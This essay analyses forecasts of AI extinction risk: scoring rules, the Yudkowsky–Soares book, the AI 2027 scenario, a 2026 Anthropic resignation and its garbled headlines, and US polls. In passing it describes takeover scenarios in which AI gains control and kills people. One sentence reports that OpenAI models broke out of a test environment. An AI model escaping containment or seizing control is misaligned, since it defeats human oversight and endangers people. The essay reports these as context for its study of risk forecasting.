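- **Counting similar cases.** Insurers do this with car accidents. Nothing that has happened before is similar enough to extinction by AI, and the extinction of animal species says little about whether anyone will build superintelligent machines or lose control of them.
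- **Deducing it from a theory.** Astronomers can estimate the danger from large asteroids because they have counted thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. No comparable theory predicts the behaviour of future AI systems and governments.
- **Relying on judgement.** This leaves what they call "feelings dressed up as numbers", which in the 2022 tournament differed between participants by a factor of more than 100.

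In their view, a good record on other questions is not enough to justify the third method, because ordinary scores barely penalize exaggerating small risks. They imagine one forecaster who always knows and reports the true probability, and another who also knows it but never forecasts below 1%. If the two forecast different events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the 1% floor changes only one forecast in a hundred, and by less than a percentage point. It would take about a trillion forecasts for the first forecaster to be 95% likely to have the better Brier score.

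That number depends heavily on the set-up. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 500 unrelated events and is right, about five should happen, and the chance that none will is less than one in a hundred. If the true chance of each event is one in a million, almost certainly none will happen. So researchers can catch gross exaggeration of small risks by asking many questions about rare events. They still cannot show that skill with such questions carries over to AI catastrophe, which is the more serious part of the objection.

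Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who worry about AI are more likely to take up forecasting it, and under some scoring rules, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that happens receives an infinite penalty, which encourages rounding up. Narayanan and Kapoor leave aside reasons why estimates might be too low, since they think the burden of proof lies with people who want to restrict AI. If they had to choose, they would trust superforecasters over AI experts. The case for that preference looks weaker now that superforecasters have done no better than experts overall and worse on AI questions.

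Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not restrict AI development on the basis of such forecasts, and should choose policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. They also say that restrictions would probably make catastrophe more likely. One reader replied under the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident of that claim, or that restrictions are unnecessary. The reader asked why policies should not also have to be worthwhile if the risk is high. Declining to act is a decision too, and it makes sense only if the risk is low enough or the available measures are bad enough.

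A government can often decide without knowing the probability precisely. Suppose a safety measure would halve the risk of extinction and is worth adopting if it lowers that risk by at least 0.05 percentage points. The measure is then worthwhile for anyone who puts the risk at 0.1% or more, including the median superforecaster (0.38%) and the median AI expert (3%). A participant on the sceptical side of the follow-up similarly said that a 1% chance of losing most of humanity called for the same response as a 25% chance.

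A more expensive measure, such as halting AI development, might have to lower the risk by a full percentage point to be worthwhile. If it also halved the risk, the median expert would support it and the median superforecaster would not. Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism is strongest here, because the decision depends on the size of the risk, which experts and superforecasters still disagreed about after months of paid discussion.

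## Case reports of a book, a dated scenario and a resignation

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a treaty that bans progress towards superhuman AI, with inspections of large computing clusters and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centres in rogue states. A worldwide halt to AI development is about the most expensive safety measure anyone has proposed, so its supporters have to convince people that the danger is very large, as the book tries to do.

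Their book is one of three recent cases in which a confident claim about AI reached a large public and left a good written record. The others are the scenario AI 2027 and the warnings that Anthropic researchers gave in September 2026. These cases help show how people word a forecast and how others repeat it, but they are much weaker evidence of why anybody believes it.

### The case for a title without "probably"

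The book's thesis is narrower than its title. It concerns *artificial superintelligence*, an AI that exceeds every human at almost every mental task. Yudkowsky and Soares write that if anyone builds one "using anything remotely like current techniques", everyone on Earth will die. They give no date and are reluctant to state a probability, but Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* puts it at around 95–99%. According to *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), Yudkowsky once told a New York Times columnist that he had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI.

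The simplest defence of the title is that Yudkowsky and Soares believe it. *The title is reasonable*, an essay by a reader somewhat less sure than they are, answers the charge of exaggeration by pointing to their years of consistent writing. Someone who expects everyone to die but writes "there are serious risks" is misreporting their own view. Yudkowsky and Soares say in their online notes that they did not mean to convey "complete certitude". They compare the title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison, even though a doctor might conceivably save him.

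Their other defence is political. When Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, once asked their organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, why he should fund it over its better-connected rivals, the answer was "moral clarity". Yudkowsky thinks moderates sound absurd when they warn that AI might end life on Earth and then ask companies to accept voluntary audits. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* compares his position to grounding a plane that has a 50% chance of crashing and running the tests afterwards.

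The analogy is a good argument for a bold demand but a poor one for a confident forecast, because even a 50% chance of a crash would keep the plane on the ground. A campaigner could say "I don't know whether this will kill us, so ban it" and be just as clear about what to do.

Hedged warnings may still fail because of motivated reasoning, which caveats make easier. Alexander suspects that when a claim would change everything if true, but isn't obviously true, many people conclude that it must be false because changing everything would be inconvenient. He admits to treating claims about falling sperm counts this way. He thinks the habit would have prevented the forced sterilisations that followed the overpopulation scare, but that it left countries unprepared for COVID-19 while the virus was still confined to China.

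Nobody has tested whether this book's certainty moves the public better than caution would. Alexander notes that moderates and hardliners both arrived at their messages sincerely, and that both groups happen to think their own message is the better publicity. That coincidence is a reason to discount both opinions about publicity. The defender of the title was surprised by how many national security figures endorsed the book, which suggests that the tone did not repel everyone, but publishers don't print refusals, so we don't know how many people declined to endorse it.

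### The case against it

The most substantial complaint is that Yudkowsky and Soares move between a qualified claim and an unqualified one. *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, a review by an AI safety researcher who used to work with them, accepts something like the qualified claim, that a superintelligence built with today's techniques in a world like today's would kill everyone. The book's title makes the unqualified claim, which also requires assuming that nothing important will change before anyone builds one.

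The reviewer expects a great deal to change. Decades might pass, fairly powerful AI might be around for years beforehand, and researchers would have seen their systems misbehave many times. Yudkowsky and Soares are confident that none of this would save us, but the reviewer found almost no argument for this view in their book.

The missing step can make a large difference. Suppose someone gives the qualified claim 95%. They also see an even chance that better techniques and more experience will have cut the danger to 20% by the time anyone can build a superintelligence. Their probability that everyone dies if anyone builds it is then:

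(0.5 × 95%) + (0.5 × 20%) = 57.5%

That number is appalling and would justify most of what Yudkowsky and Soares want, but it falls far short of the certainty in their book's title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

*The title is reasonable* replies that the thesis covers only current techniques, so anyone who expects techniques to improve doesn't disagree with it. This makes the thesis easier to defend but less informative, since most people want to know what will happen with the techniques that companies will use. A reader of the critical review gave a better reply, comparing the hope that AI will solve its own safety problems in time to going from alchemy to a successful first moon landing in about three years. If that comparison is right, the expected improvements won't arrive and the missing step in the argument is sound. The main disagreement between the two sides is whether those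 improvements will arrive, which the book's title doesn't indicate.

Critics also fear that overconfident forecasts will damage the credibility of everyone who warns about AI. In the adviser experiments, people punished advisers for overconfidence once they could see that the advisers were wrong. Nobody can test forecasts about superintelligence that way until someone builds it, so any earlier loss of credibility would have to come from visible disagreement among experts or from details that look wrong.

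The book's story about an AI called Sable includes some details that can be checked. It begins when Sable is able to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. Kraus found it seriously implausible that a world with such capable AI would have no meaningful regulation, or that nobody would suspect AI of starting a plague. By September 2026, senators from both American parties were publicly alarmed about AI, which gives his objection some support. But their alarm may still not be enough, and Kraus thought it far too early for sceptics to declare victory.

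### An evening at Harvard

In March 2026 Soares presented the book's argument at a public lecture at Harvard. He spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a physicist at the university, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as the possibility that language models understand human values better because they learn from human writing. Audience questions took another 13 minutes. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event.

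About 180 people came, and 89 completed both surveys. Participants chose among seven ranges for the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or permanent disempowerment, and the median answer moved up by one range, from 40–60% to 60–80%. Expressed as a rise from 50% to 70%, the change looks larger than it was. The mean rose by about six percentage points, and 54 of the 89 gave the same answer both times.

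The changes depended strongly on how much people had already heard about the subject.

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Mean change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

At first sight, this fits the theory of the need for closure. Newcomers seized on a confident forecast, while people with settled views kept them. Newcomers' certainty about their answers also rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole audience.

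But the theory's prediction is about people with a *high need for closure*, and Kestin and Soares did not measure that need. The 1993 persuasion experiments compared people with high and low need for closure, whereas the Harvard results show only a difference between newcomers and experts, which almost any theory of persuasion predicts. Seizing would also produce the link between higher estimates and greater confidence, which Kestin and Soares take as a sign that people were updating their beliefs on the arguments.

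Learning is probably the best single explanation, since newcomers had more to learn. It explains less well why the groups gave similar estimates before the event but the less familiar people gave higher ones afterwards. If newcomers had merely caught up with the experts, their estimates should have ended up near the experts'. They may have heard the best case for danger and only a sample of the replies. They may also have been right and the experts complacent. Ten self-described experts, two of whom changed their estimates, are too few to settle much.

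Several features of the study could have exaggerated the effect. The audience had chosen to attend an evening about a book with this title, and 93% agreed before the talk that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. There was no control group. The survey was anonymous, but newcomers with no firm view may still have been the most willing to give the answer Soares plainly hoped for. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and those who left unimpressed may have been less likely to fill in the second.

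Another problem is that participants answered the familiarity question only at the end. Someone who had just learned a lot might well decide they had known "a little" beforehand, and someone who had learned nothing new might say "a great deal". The table would then partly group people by how much the talk had affected them.

Kestin's counterarguments did not reverse the effect, although counterarguments seem to have done so in AI Impacts' first poll. Soares was there to answer Kestin's, which would not be possible with a printed list of objections. Nobody gave a hedged version of the talk for comparison, so the evening provides no evidence on whether Soares's certainty helped or hurt.

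### A year in the title

Yudkowsky and Soares avoided dates, but AI 2027 describes month by month how AI systems might automate AI research during 2027 and become superintelligent by the end of that year. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published the scenario in April 2025 with four co-authors, including Alexander. In one of its two endings, AI kills nearly everyone in 2030, and in the other, the AI's developers slow down and humans survive.

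Alexander writes that he joined the team because it could tell a story about superintelligence that didn't sound like bad science fiction. He calls the resulting story "boring" and means it as praise. In it, companies gradually hand an AI control of the economy because doing so makes them money. Readers who would dismiss Sable as absurd might take AI 2027 seriously, though its plausible details can also lead them to overestimate its probability, an error known as the conjunction fallacy.

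The year attracted much of the attention. The New York Times headlined an interview with Kokotajlo "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination." Kokotajlo's own median for human-level AI was already 2028 when the scenario appeared, and his co-authors' medians were later. They had chosen 2027 because it was their mode, the most likely year.

A mode can be much earlier than a median, and can also be very likely to be wrong. Take a forecaster with these probabilities for when human-level AI arrives:

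| Year | Chance of arrival in that year | Chance of arrival by the end of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10% | 10% |
| 2027 | 20% | 30% |
| 2028 | 15% | 45% |
| 2029 | 10% | 55% |
| Later or never | 45% | |

This forecaster considers 2027 the most likely year but gives it a 20% chance, and the forecaster's median is 2029. "AI 2027" is a fair title for the most likely story, but most people who see a year in a title will assume it is the forecast.

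In November 2025 Kokotajlo said that progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario and that his estimate was now around 2030, with a lot of uncertainty. The team added a note to its website explaining that 2027 had been the single most likely year in its forecast. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, objected that people who call something AI 2027 and then expect 2030 should change the name, or at least do more than add a footnote. At the end of December the team published a new model that put the full automation of coding about three years later than its old model had. The Guardian reported the change under the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity."

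The team replied that journalists had made substantial errors, partly by treating 2027 as its earlier median. The date had moved, but by less than journalists implied. Krishnan's complaint is still partly fair, because the precise year helped the scenario spread, and it is reasonable to hold the team to a date it benefited from.

By April 2026 the team had moved its dates earlier again, because AI was improving faster than it had expected over the winter. Someone who read only the January headline would have thought the forecasters were backing away from their predictions. The year 2027 has not begun, and Todd estimates that events have moved at 70–90% of the scenario's speed, so it is too early to call the scenario a success or a failure.

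A forecaster who responds to evidence should sometimes move a date later and sometimes earlier, though frequent revision can look like weakness. If others can predict the direction of the next revision, the forecaster should already have made it, so a date that always stays a few years away is suspicious. Unlike forecasters who quietly drop their old dates, the team has also graded its predictions for 2025, and found that events had moved at roughly two thirds of the scenario's pace.

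### When prophecy fails

People who mock AI forecasters often compare them to doomsday cults. The classic study of such a group is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They and their assistants secretly joined a small group around Dorothy Martin, a woman near Chicago who believed aliens were sending her messages. She predicted that a great flood would come on 21 December 1954 and that a flying saucer would rescue believers.

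Neither came. According to the researchers, Martin received a new message in the early morning that the group's faith had saved the world, and members who had avoided reporters now called them. Festinger explained this by *cognitive dissonance*, the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash. Members had given up jobs and possessions, so admitting the error would have been very painful. Winning converts made it easier to keep believing.

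The historical record may not support this. In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025), Thomas Kelly used Festinger's newly opened papers to argue that the group had sought converts before the flood date, and that most members gave up the belief soon afterwards. He also found that the researchers had interfered. Riecken had let the group treat him as a spiritual authority and used that position to influence what it did. If Kelly is right, the most famous example of people clinging to a failed forecast is a poor one.

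This removes a reason to assume that people who worry about AI will hold their beliefs more firmly if nothing happens by 2027. It doesn't refute cognitive dissonance, which has other evidence behind it, and some religious groups have certainly survived failed dates. Unlike the group Festinger described, Kokotajlo's team announced its doubts publicly before the date arrived. How its readers responded is unknown. Someone who quit a degree because of AI 2027 has more reason to cling to the date than Kokotajlo's team does.

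### Two warnings become one

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He wrote on X that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, and Samuel Marks, who leads its work on supervising very capable AI, supported him the same night. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes all three, and their claims differ more than they seem to.

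| Speaker | Whose belief | Outcome | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | "The people building AI" | AI kills "us all" | End of the decade | "Could" |
| Hubinger | His own | AI kills all humans | Within ten years | More than 10% |
| Marks | AI developers | Extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" | Next few years | "Could" |

Coxon was reporting what other people believe and gave no number. Hubinger gave a number, but for a period that runs until 2036.

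Some headlines mix the two men's claims. *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon* (Chen, 2026) combines Hubinger's number with Coxon's deadline and attributes both to Coxon, although the article attributes the number correctly. *Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Kill All Humans By 2036* (Leong, 2026) gives Coxon a date that matches Hubinger's ten years. It also calls him a safety researcher, which he wasn't, and this makes him sound like more of an authority on the danger.

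Smaller changes also tended to make the claim firmer. Maxwell's *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (2026) changed "more than 10%" to 10%, which is lower but more precise. The summary for Open Magazine's *‘AI could kill us all’* (2026) turned Hubinger's public estimate into a double-digit risk that "some experts privately fear". Even Axios, which printed the posts in full, opened by saying that all three researchers had warned of destruction "this decade".

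The combined claim is much more alarming than Hubinger's. If he had meant exactly 10%, spread evenly over ten years, the chance of extinction by the end of 2030 would be about 4%. It should probably be even lower, because he said that the risk from current models is low and that he worries about the superintelligence that might follow. "More than 10%" allows higher figures, but nobody had said 10% by 2030.

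Hubinger began his reply with "Jacob is correct here", which made the mistake easy and gave The New Indian Express's *'AI could kill us by decade-end'* (2026) some justification for a headline in which a safety executive "backs claim". Headlines are also short, and Coxon was the one who had resigned. These are more likely causes of the mistake than any wish to frighten people or to satisfy a craving for definite answers.

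Other journalists kept the claims separate. CBS News and TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (2026) attributed the 10% to a colleague, and The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message* pointed out that Hubinger's forecast covered a longer period. At least one retelling, an article from Fortune (2026), was milder than the original, changing "the people building AI" to "some" of them and "kill us all" to "threaten human life". Nobody seems to have done a count across all the coverage, so these examples show that some headlines merged the claims, but not how often.

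Coxon's proposal got less prominence than his fears. He thought that avoiding catastrophe might take a temporary ban on improving AI's capabilities. He also wrote that well-meaning people at Anthropic keep building AI because they believe nobody else will act responsibly. That gives readers an argument to evaluate, rather than a date and a percentage they can only believe or disbelieve.

### Why this warning spread

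Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares it with two earlier resignation posts. Jan Leike's, on leaving OpenAI in May 2024, had 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's, on leaving Anthropic in February 2026, had about a million. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate with a far better claim to expertise than Coxon, left Google in 2023 and put the chance of catastrophe at 10–20%.

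Coxon sounded surer than some of his predecessors and named a deadline, but a lot else was different too. Serving colleagues backed him in public, and OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment that summer. Most Americans had also turned against new data centres since the spring, so many people already disliked the industry and had a reason to want the warning to be true, or at least to be heard.

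Lichtenberg's other explanation is an *availability cascade*, Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for the process by which a belief seems more plausible the more people hear it. A cascade can begin almost by accident, for instance when a few large accounts share a post early. It can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of the audience isn't evidence that Coxon was right.

The number of views isn't evidence that the audience agreed with him either. At one point Lichtenberg treats the 100 million views as 100 million accounts that accept the subject as respectable. But one account can produce several views, and people also look at posts they think are ridiculous.

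Some people may have believed Coxon because of what he gave up. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he no longer gained from talking up the company. Giving up shares is better evidence of sincerity than a firm tone because it is harder to fake, but sincere insiders can be wrong. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, remembers hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that runaway self-improvement was months away. Newport's title shows another way retelling can change a forecast, by turning a warning into a threat.

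### The "hoax" reply

On 14 September President Donald Trump answered with at least as much confidence. The Daily News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' claims 'conspiracy' against AI, data centers* (2026) reports that he posted that AI "destroying Humanity" was a hoax and that efforts to limit the technology were part of a "SICK conspiracy". He gave no probability and made no exceptions. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) adds that he called himself a sufficient guardrail against rogue AI, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that the danger is a hoax.

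Trump also changed the claim he was rejecting. RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026) quotes a post in which he described the hoax as the idea that "Robots will be marching into our Cities". Coxon had written about software that can hack anything and acquire money and power. Marching robots make the warning sound like a film, which makes it easier to laugh at.

Calling something a hoax accuses people of deliberate deception, which is much easier to check than a forecast of extinction. The evidence is against the accusation. Coxon gave up his shares, Hubinger embarrassed his employer by admitting that it had no plan for making superintelligence safe, and Yudkowsky has said much the same thing for about twenty years. Axios reports a more moderate suspicion among critics, that the companies exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and invite regulation that would suit them. That is possible,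 but it fits executives better than an employee who has just resigned. None of this shows that the danger is real, so Trump could be wrong about the researchers' honesty and still be right that AI won't destroy humanity.

Like any confident dismissal, Trump's reply offered both certainty and good news. Many Americans trust or distrust him on everything, so supporters who agreed with him might have been responding to his certainty, the good news or their trust in him. He had softened his tone by early November, when Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China.

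### From reach to belief

Readers can trace who said what through the written record. They can compare Hubinger's post with Chen's headline to see which words changed, or compare AI 2027's original medians with the coverage of their revision. Some of the response is also well documented. Lichtenberg reports that within about two days of Coxon's post, Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell" and a former British Treasury minister had called for a treaty on superintelligence.

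No evidence shows what the public would have believed without the post. Polls taken later in September can show whether opinion had moved, but not whether the post caused the change, because by then people had heard from Coxon, Hubinger, Trump and many others, and had chosen whom to listen to. People who already feared AI were more likely to read and share Coxon's posts. Those who had seen the warning would therefore be more worried, on average, than those who hadn't, even if it had persuaded nobody.

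A pollster who happened to be interviewing people that week would have better evidence. Hardly anyone knew that Coxon was about to resign, so people interviewed on 7 September should closely resemble people interviewed on the 10th, except that the second group had heard the news. Political scientists often use coincidences like this to measure the effects of terrorist attacks and scandals. A clear difference between the two groups' answers would be good evidence that the news had changed minds, at least for a few days. But that difference would include the effects of everything that came with the news, such as the lost shares, the colleagues' support and the garbled headlines, so it couldn't show how much was due to Coxon sounding sure.

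## Polls and surveys of what people believe and who believes it

Whether Americans say they expect AI to wipe out humanity depends a lot on how pollsters ask them. In 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked American adults for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The mean answer was 26% and the median 15%. But on an earlier Rethink Priorities question, which offered answers in words rather than numbers, most people called extinction from AI "not at all likely".

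Some of that gap comes from the spread of the answers. Suppose ten people answer 0, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 30, 50, 60 and 82%. Their mean is 26% and their median is 15%, as in the survey, but four of them gave 5% or less and might well call that "not at all likely". The three highest answers account for about three quarters of the mean.

That accounts for only four people in ten. The rest of the gap probably comes from the answer format, which can change estimates of extinction a lot. Somebody who has never considered the matter can tick "not at all likely" without much thought. If asked to type a percentage instead, the same person may feel that 0% claims too much and enter 10. AI Impacts' polls, which also asked for numbers, produced a similar median and mean. People therefore seem fairly consistent when they have to give a number, but that doesn't mean 15% is what the typical American really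 believes.

### The polls of September 2026

Newer polls mostly use words rather than numbers. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, reports answers to the question "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Between 13 and 15 September, the London firm Public First asked 2,064 adults for Politico how great the risk was that advanced AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). A few months earlier, a poll described in The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) asked 3,008 registered voters whether extinction because of AI was likely.

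| What people said | When | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Very or somewhat concerned about a threat to human survival | September | 73% |
| At least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | September | 63% |
| Human extinction because of AI is likely | May–June | 27% |
| "Almost certain" that AI could destroy humanity | September | 17% |

Fewer people give an answer when it commits them to more. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, takes the 73% to mean that most Americans believe AI could threaten humanity's survival. That is a fair reading, but this belief commits people to little. About half of the 73% said they were "very" concerned, and someone who puts the risk at 2% could sensibly say the same. The words "could potentially" also make the danger hard to rule out.

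The 17% for "almost certain" may be the least reliable figure in the table. Roser used only *probability samples*, in which the pollster picks people at random, as Quinnipiac does by dialling random telephone numbers. Many online polls instead use panels that anyone can join. One such poll found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, but when Pew Research Center put the same question to a probability sample, 3% agreed. Careless answers distort the figures for extreme opinions most, because few people really hold them. If Public First recruited its online respondents from an open panel, some of the 17% may have answered carelessly.

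People who fear for human survival may also be picturing different dangers. When the Quinnipiac University Poll asked which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. CBS News reported in the same month that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people, but a person can worry about both and still fear human misuse more. The Quinnipiac result means that the 73% must include many people whose main fear isn't the one in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Malicious use is also the most common worry among AI researchers.

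In October, Ipsos asked 2,545 adults about AI's effect on society. Roser reports that 17% called it "extremely bad" and 2% "extremely good". Negative views of AI outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys he collected.

### Whether the September warnings changed opinion

The polls above came either well before Jacob Coxon's resignation on 8 September or after it. To measure the effect of the warnings, pollsters would need to have asked an identically worded question before and after that date, and hardly any had done so about extinction.

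In March, the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 80% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned about AI. That question was about AI in general, and someone can worry about jobs or cheating in schools without worrying about survival. The lower figure in September, 73%, is therefore not evidence that a month of warnings about extinction calmed people down.

The pace of AI development offers another trap. In September 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast, as reported by Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, an account of a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. Anyone looking for an earlier figure has at least two to choose from:

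- In February 63% said AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026).
- In May the figure was 71%, according to YouGov (2026).

Opinion therefore either rose by one point or fell by seven. Pew also let people say they were not sure, and 16% did. Among those who gave an opinion, Pew's figure was 75%, which would turn the one-point rise into an eleven-point fall. We can't learn much about the warnings from any of these differences.

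Quinnipiac has repeatedly asked one question in the same form: whether AI will do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported that 55% expected more harm in March 2026, up 11 points from April 2025. In September the share was 53%.

The big rise therefore came before the warnings, and no visible rise followed them. Quinnipiac interviewed 1,397 people in March. If the September sample was about as large, chance could easily produce a two-point difference in either direction, but a real rise of more than about three points would probably not show up as a small fall.

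This is decent evidence that the warnings did not sour people's general view of AI, but poor evidence about belief in extinction. Coxon and his colleagues had said nothing about day-to-day life, and someone could have become much more afraid of superintelligence in September while still expecting a chatbot to help at work. People who already expected more harm than good could also have become far more worried without changing their answer.

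Other reports describe growing worry, including YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* and *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, the second of which appeared in the week of the warnings. These reports are a reason not to conclude that nothing changed. But a rise since an earlier poll could reflect anything that happened in between, including the other alarming AI news of summer 2026. No pollster appears to have compared people interviewed just before and just after 8 September.

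### The longer trend

Two longer series show how opinion changed before 2026. The first, from Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), gives the share of adults who feel more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life.

| 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |

Nearly all of the rise happened between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT and the first widely reported warnings about extinction both appeared. The series therefore can't be used to separate reactions to the product from reactions to the forecasts. The figure has barely moved since then, including after the publication of AI 2027 and Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

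That seems to conflict with Quinnipiac's rise of 11 points in under a year. The most likely reason is that Pew offers a middle answer, "equally concerned and excited", which 37% chose in 2026. Someone moving from hope towards worry can keep choosing that answer for years, whereas Quinnipiac's respondents must pick a side or give no opinion.

In the second series, which is closer to the subject, YouGov asks Americans how concerned they are, "if at all", that AI will end the human race. YouGov (2023) found that 46% of 20,810 adults were very or somewhat concerned in April 2023, and that the figure was 43% in November. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* describes a survey in which 36% gave those answers to what appears to be the same question by the end of 2024. YouGov then found concern rising again after March 2025.

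The fall is too large to be chance, and it happened while AI was steadily improving. Perhaps the worry of early 2023 faded as months passed and nothing terrible happened, much as Americans let flood insurance lapse in the years after a flood. If so, polls taken within weeks of a dramatic warning are a bad guide to what people will think a year later.

A commenter on *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it* thought YouGov's phrasing probably biased the answers. That would affect the measured level of concern but not the trend, since the bias would be the same each time the question was asked.

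### Party, ideology and who is in power

The rise since 2023 has been very uneven. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* gives these figures for people concerned about AI causing the end of humanity:

| | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 42% | 61% |
| Conservatives | 45% | 44% |

These figures cover only the start and end of the three years. Concern in the whole population dipped to 36% in late 2024, so conservatives may well have become less worried and then more worried again. The rise among liberals could have come at any time in between, so it provides no evidence about September's warnings either.

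Pew's data on general concern about AI show a similar reversal. From 2021, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited about AI. By 2025, the Republican share had fallen nine points from 2023, to 50%, and the Democratic share had risen to 51%, according to Pew text reposted by prorevnews (2026). Roser reports that in June 2026 the shares were 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans.

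The need for closure can't explain this well. It is a fairly stable trait, so it should not produce a change of 19 points in three years, and certainly not among liberals alone. A 2003 review by John Jost and colleagues also found that conservatives tend to score somewhat higher on it. If wanting a definite answer had led people to accept warnings of doom, conservatives should have moved at least as far as liberals did. A flat dismissal is just as definite as a warning, so conservatives could have met the same need by accepting one from a president many of them trust. In that case, party would explain most of the difference, since it determines which answer a person seizes on.

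Party loyalty fits the timing much better. People often take their view of an unfamiliar issue from politicians they already support. Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025 and championed the AI industry, which gave Republicans a reason to relax about AI and Democrats a reason to worry.

The reversal may reflect judgements about policy rather than party loyalty, since the danger from AI depends partly on what the government does about it. A liberal who thinks Trump will let companies build whatever they like has good reason to raise their estimate of the risk when he takes office, and a conservative who distrusted Joe Biden's regulators has reason to lower theirs. Researchers could help distinguish loyalty from judgement by attributing the same warning to a Democrat, a Republican or nobody, and seeing whose estimates change.

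Party differences are also smaller on extinction than on some other questions. In Politico's poll, 70% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 60% of Trump's saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. Trump called the danger a hoax while the interviews were under way, so his supporters had little time to adopt his view. Labow reports a 22-point gap on whether AI is developing too fast (76% of Democrats, 54% of Republicans), but similar shares of both parties wanted the government to make human control of AI a high priority.

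In May, 77% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans told YouGov that AI was moving too fast, a gap of only nine points. The parties may have moved apart over the summer, or the two pollsters' different results may reflect their methods. A third survey using either pollster's exact question would help show which explanation is right.

### Trust in the people giving the warnings

Trust is another rival explanation to the need for closure. In a September Quinnipiac University poll, 74% of Americans said they trusted the leaders of AI companies not so much (29%) or not at all (45%). Only 3% trusted them a lot.

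Yet these leaders were among the people warning about AI. On 12 September Dario Amodei called on companies to slow down, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed with him, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Politico's poll suggests that the public did not entirely discount such warnings. About half of Americans thought that AI leaders who warn of humanity's death genuinely believe it, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

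Together, the two polls imply that at least roughly a quarter of Americans distrust AI leaders but think they mean what they say about extinction. These views are reasonable together, since someone can believe a warning and be more frightened because they distrust the people in control.

Distrust can raise or lower belief in AI risk. One person hears Amodei's warning, suspects a sales pitch and relaxes. Another, equally suspicious, concludes that someone untrustworthy is building something dangerous. A pollster who asks only about trust will find a weak link between trust and belief in extinction risk, even if trust strongly affects what both people believe.

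Trust in scientists may help to explain the change among liberals. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 and found that AI was not a polarised issue, but that the parties differed in how much they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. Democrats generally trust scientists more. If both parties hear the same warning from the same researchers, Democrats' concern should therefore rise more, even if nobody craves certainty or follows a politician. But this doesn't explain why Republicans were more worried than Democrats in 2023, when many of the same researchers were already giving the same warnings.

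### Apocalyptic beliefs, knowledge and age

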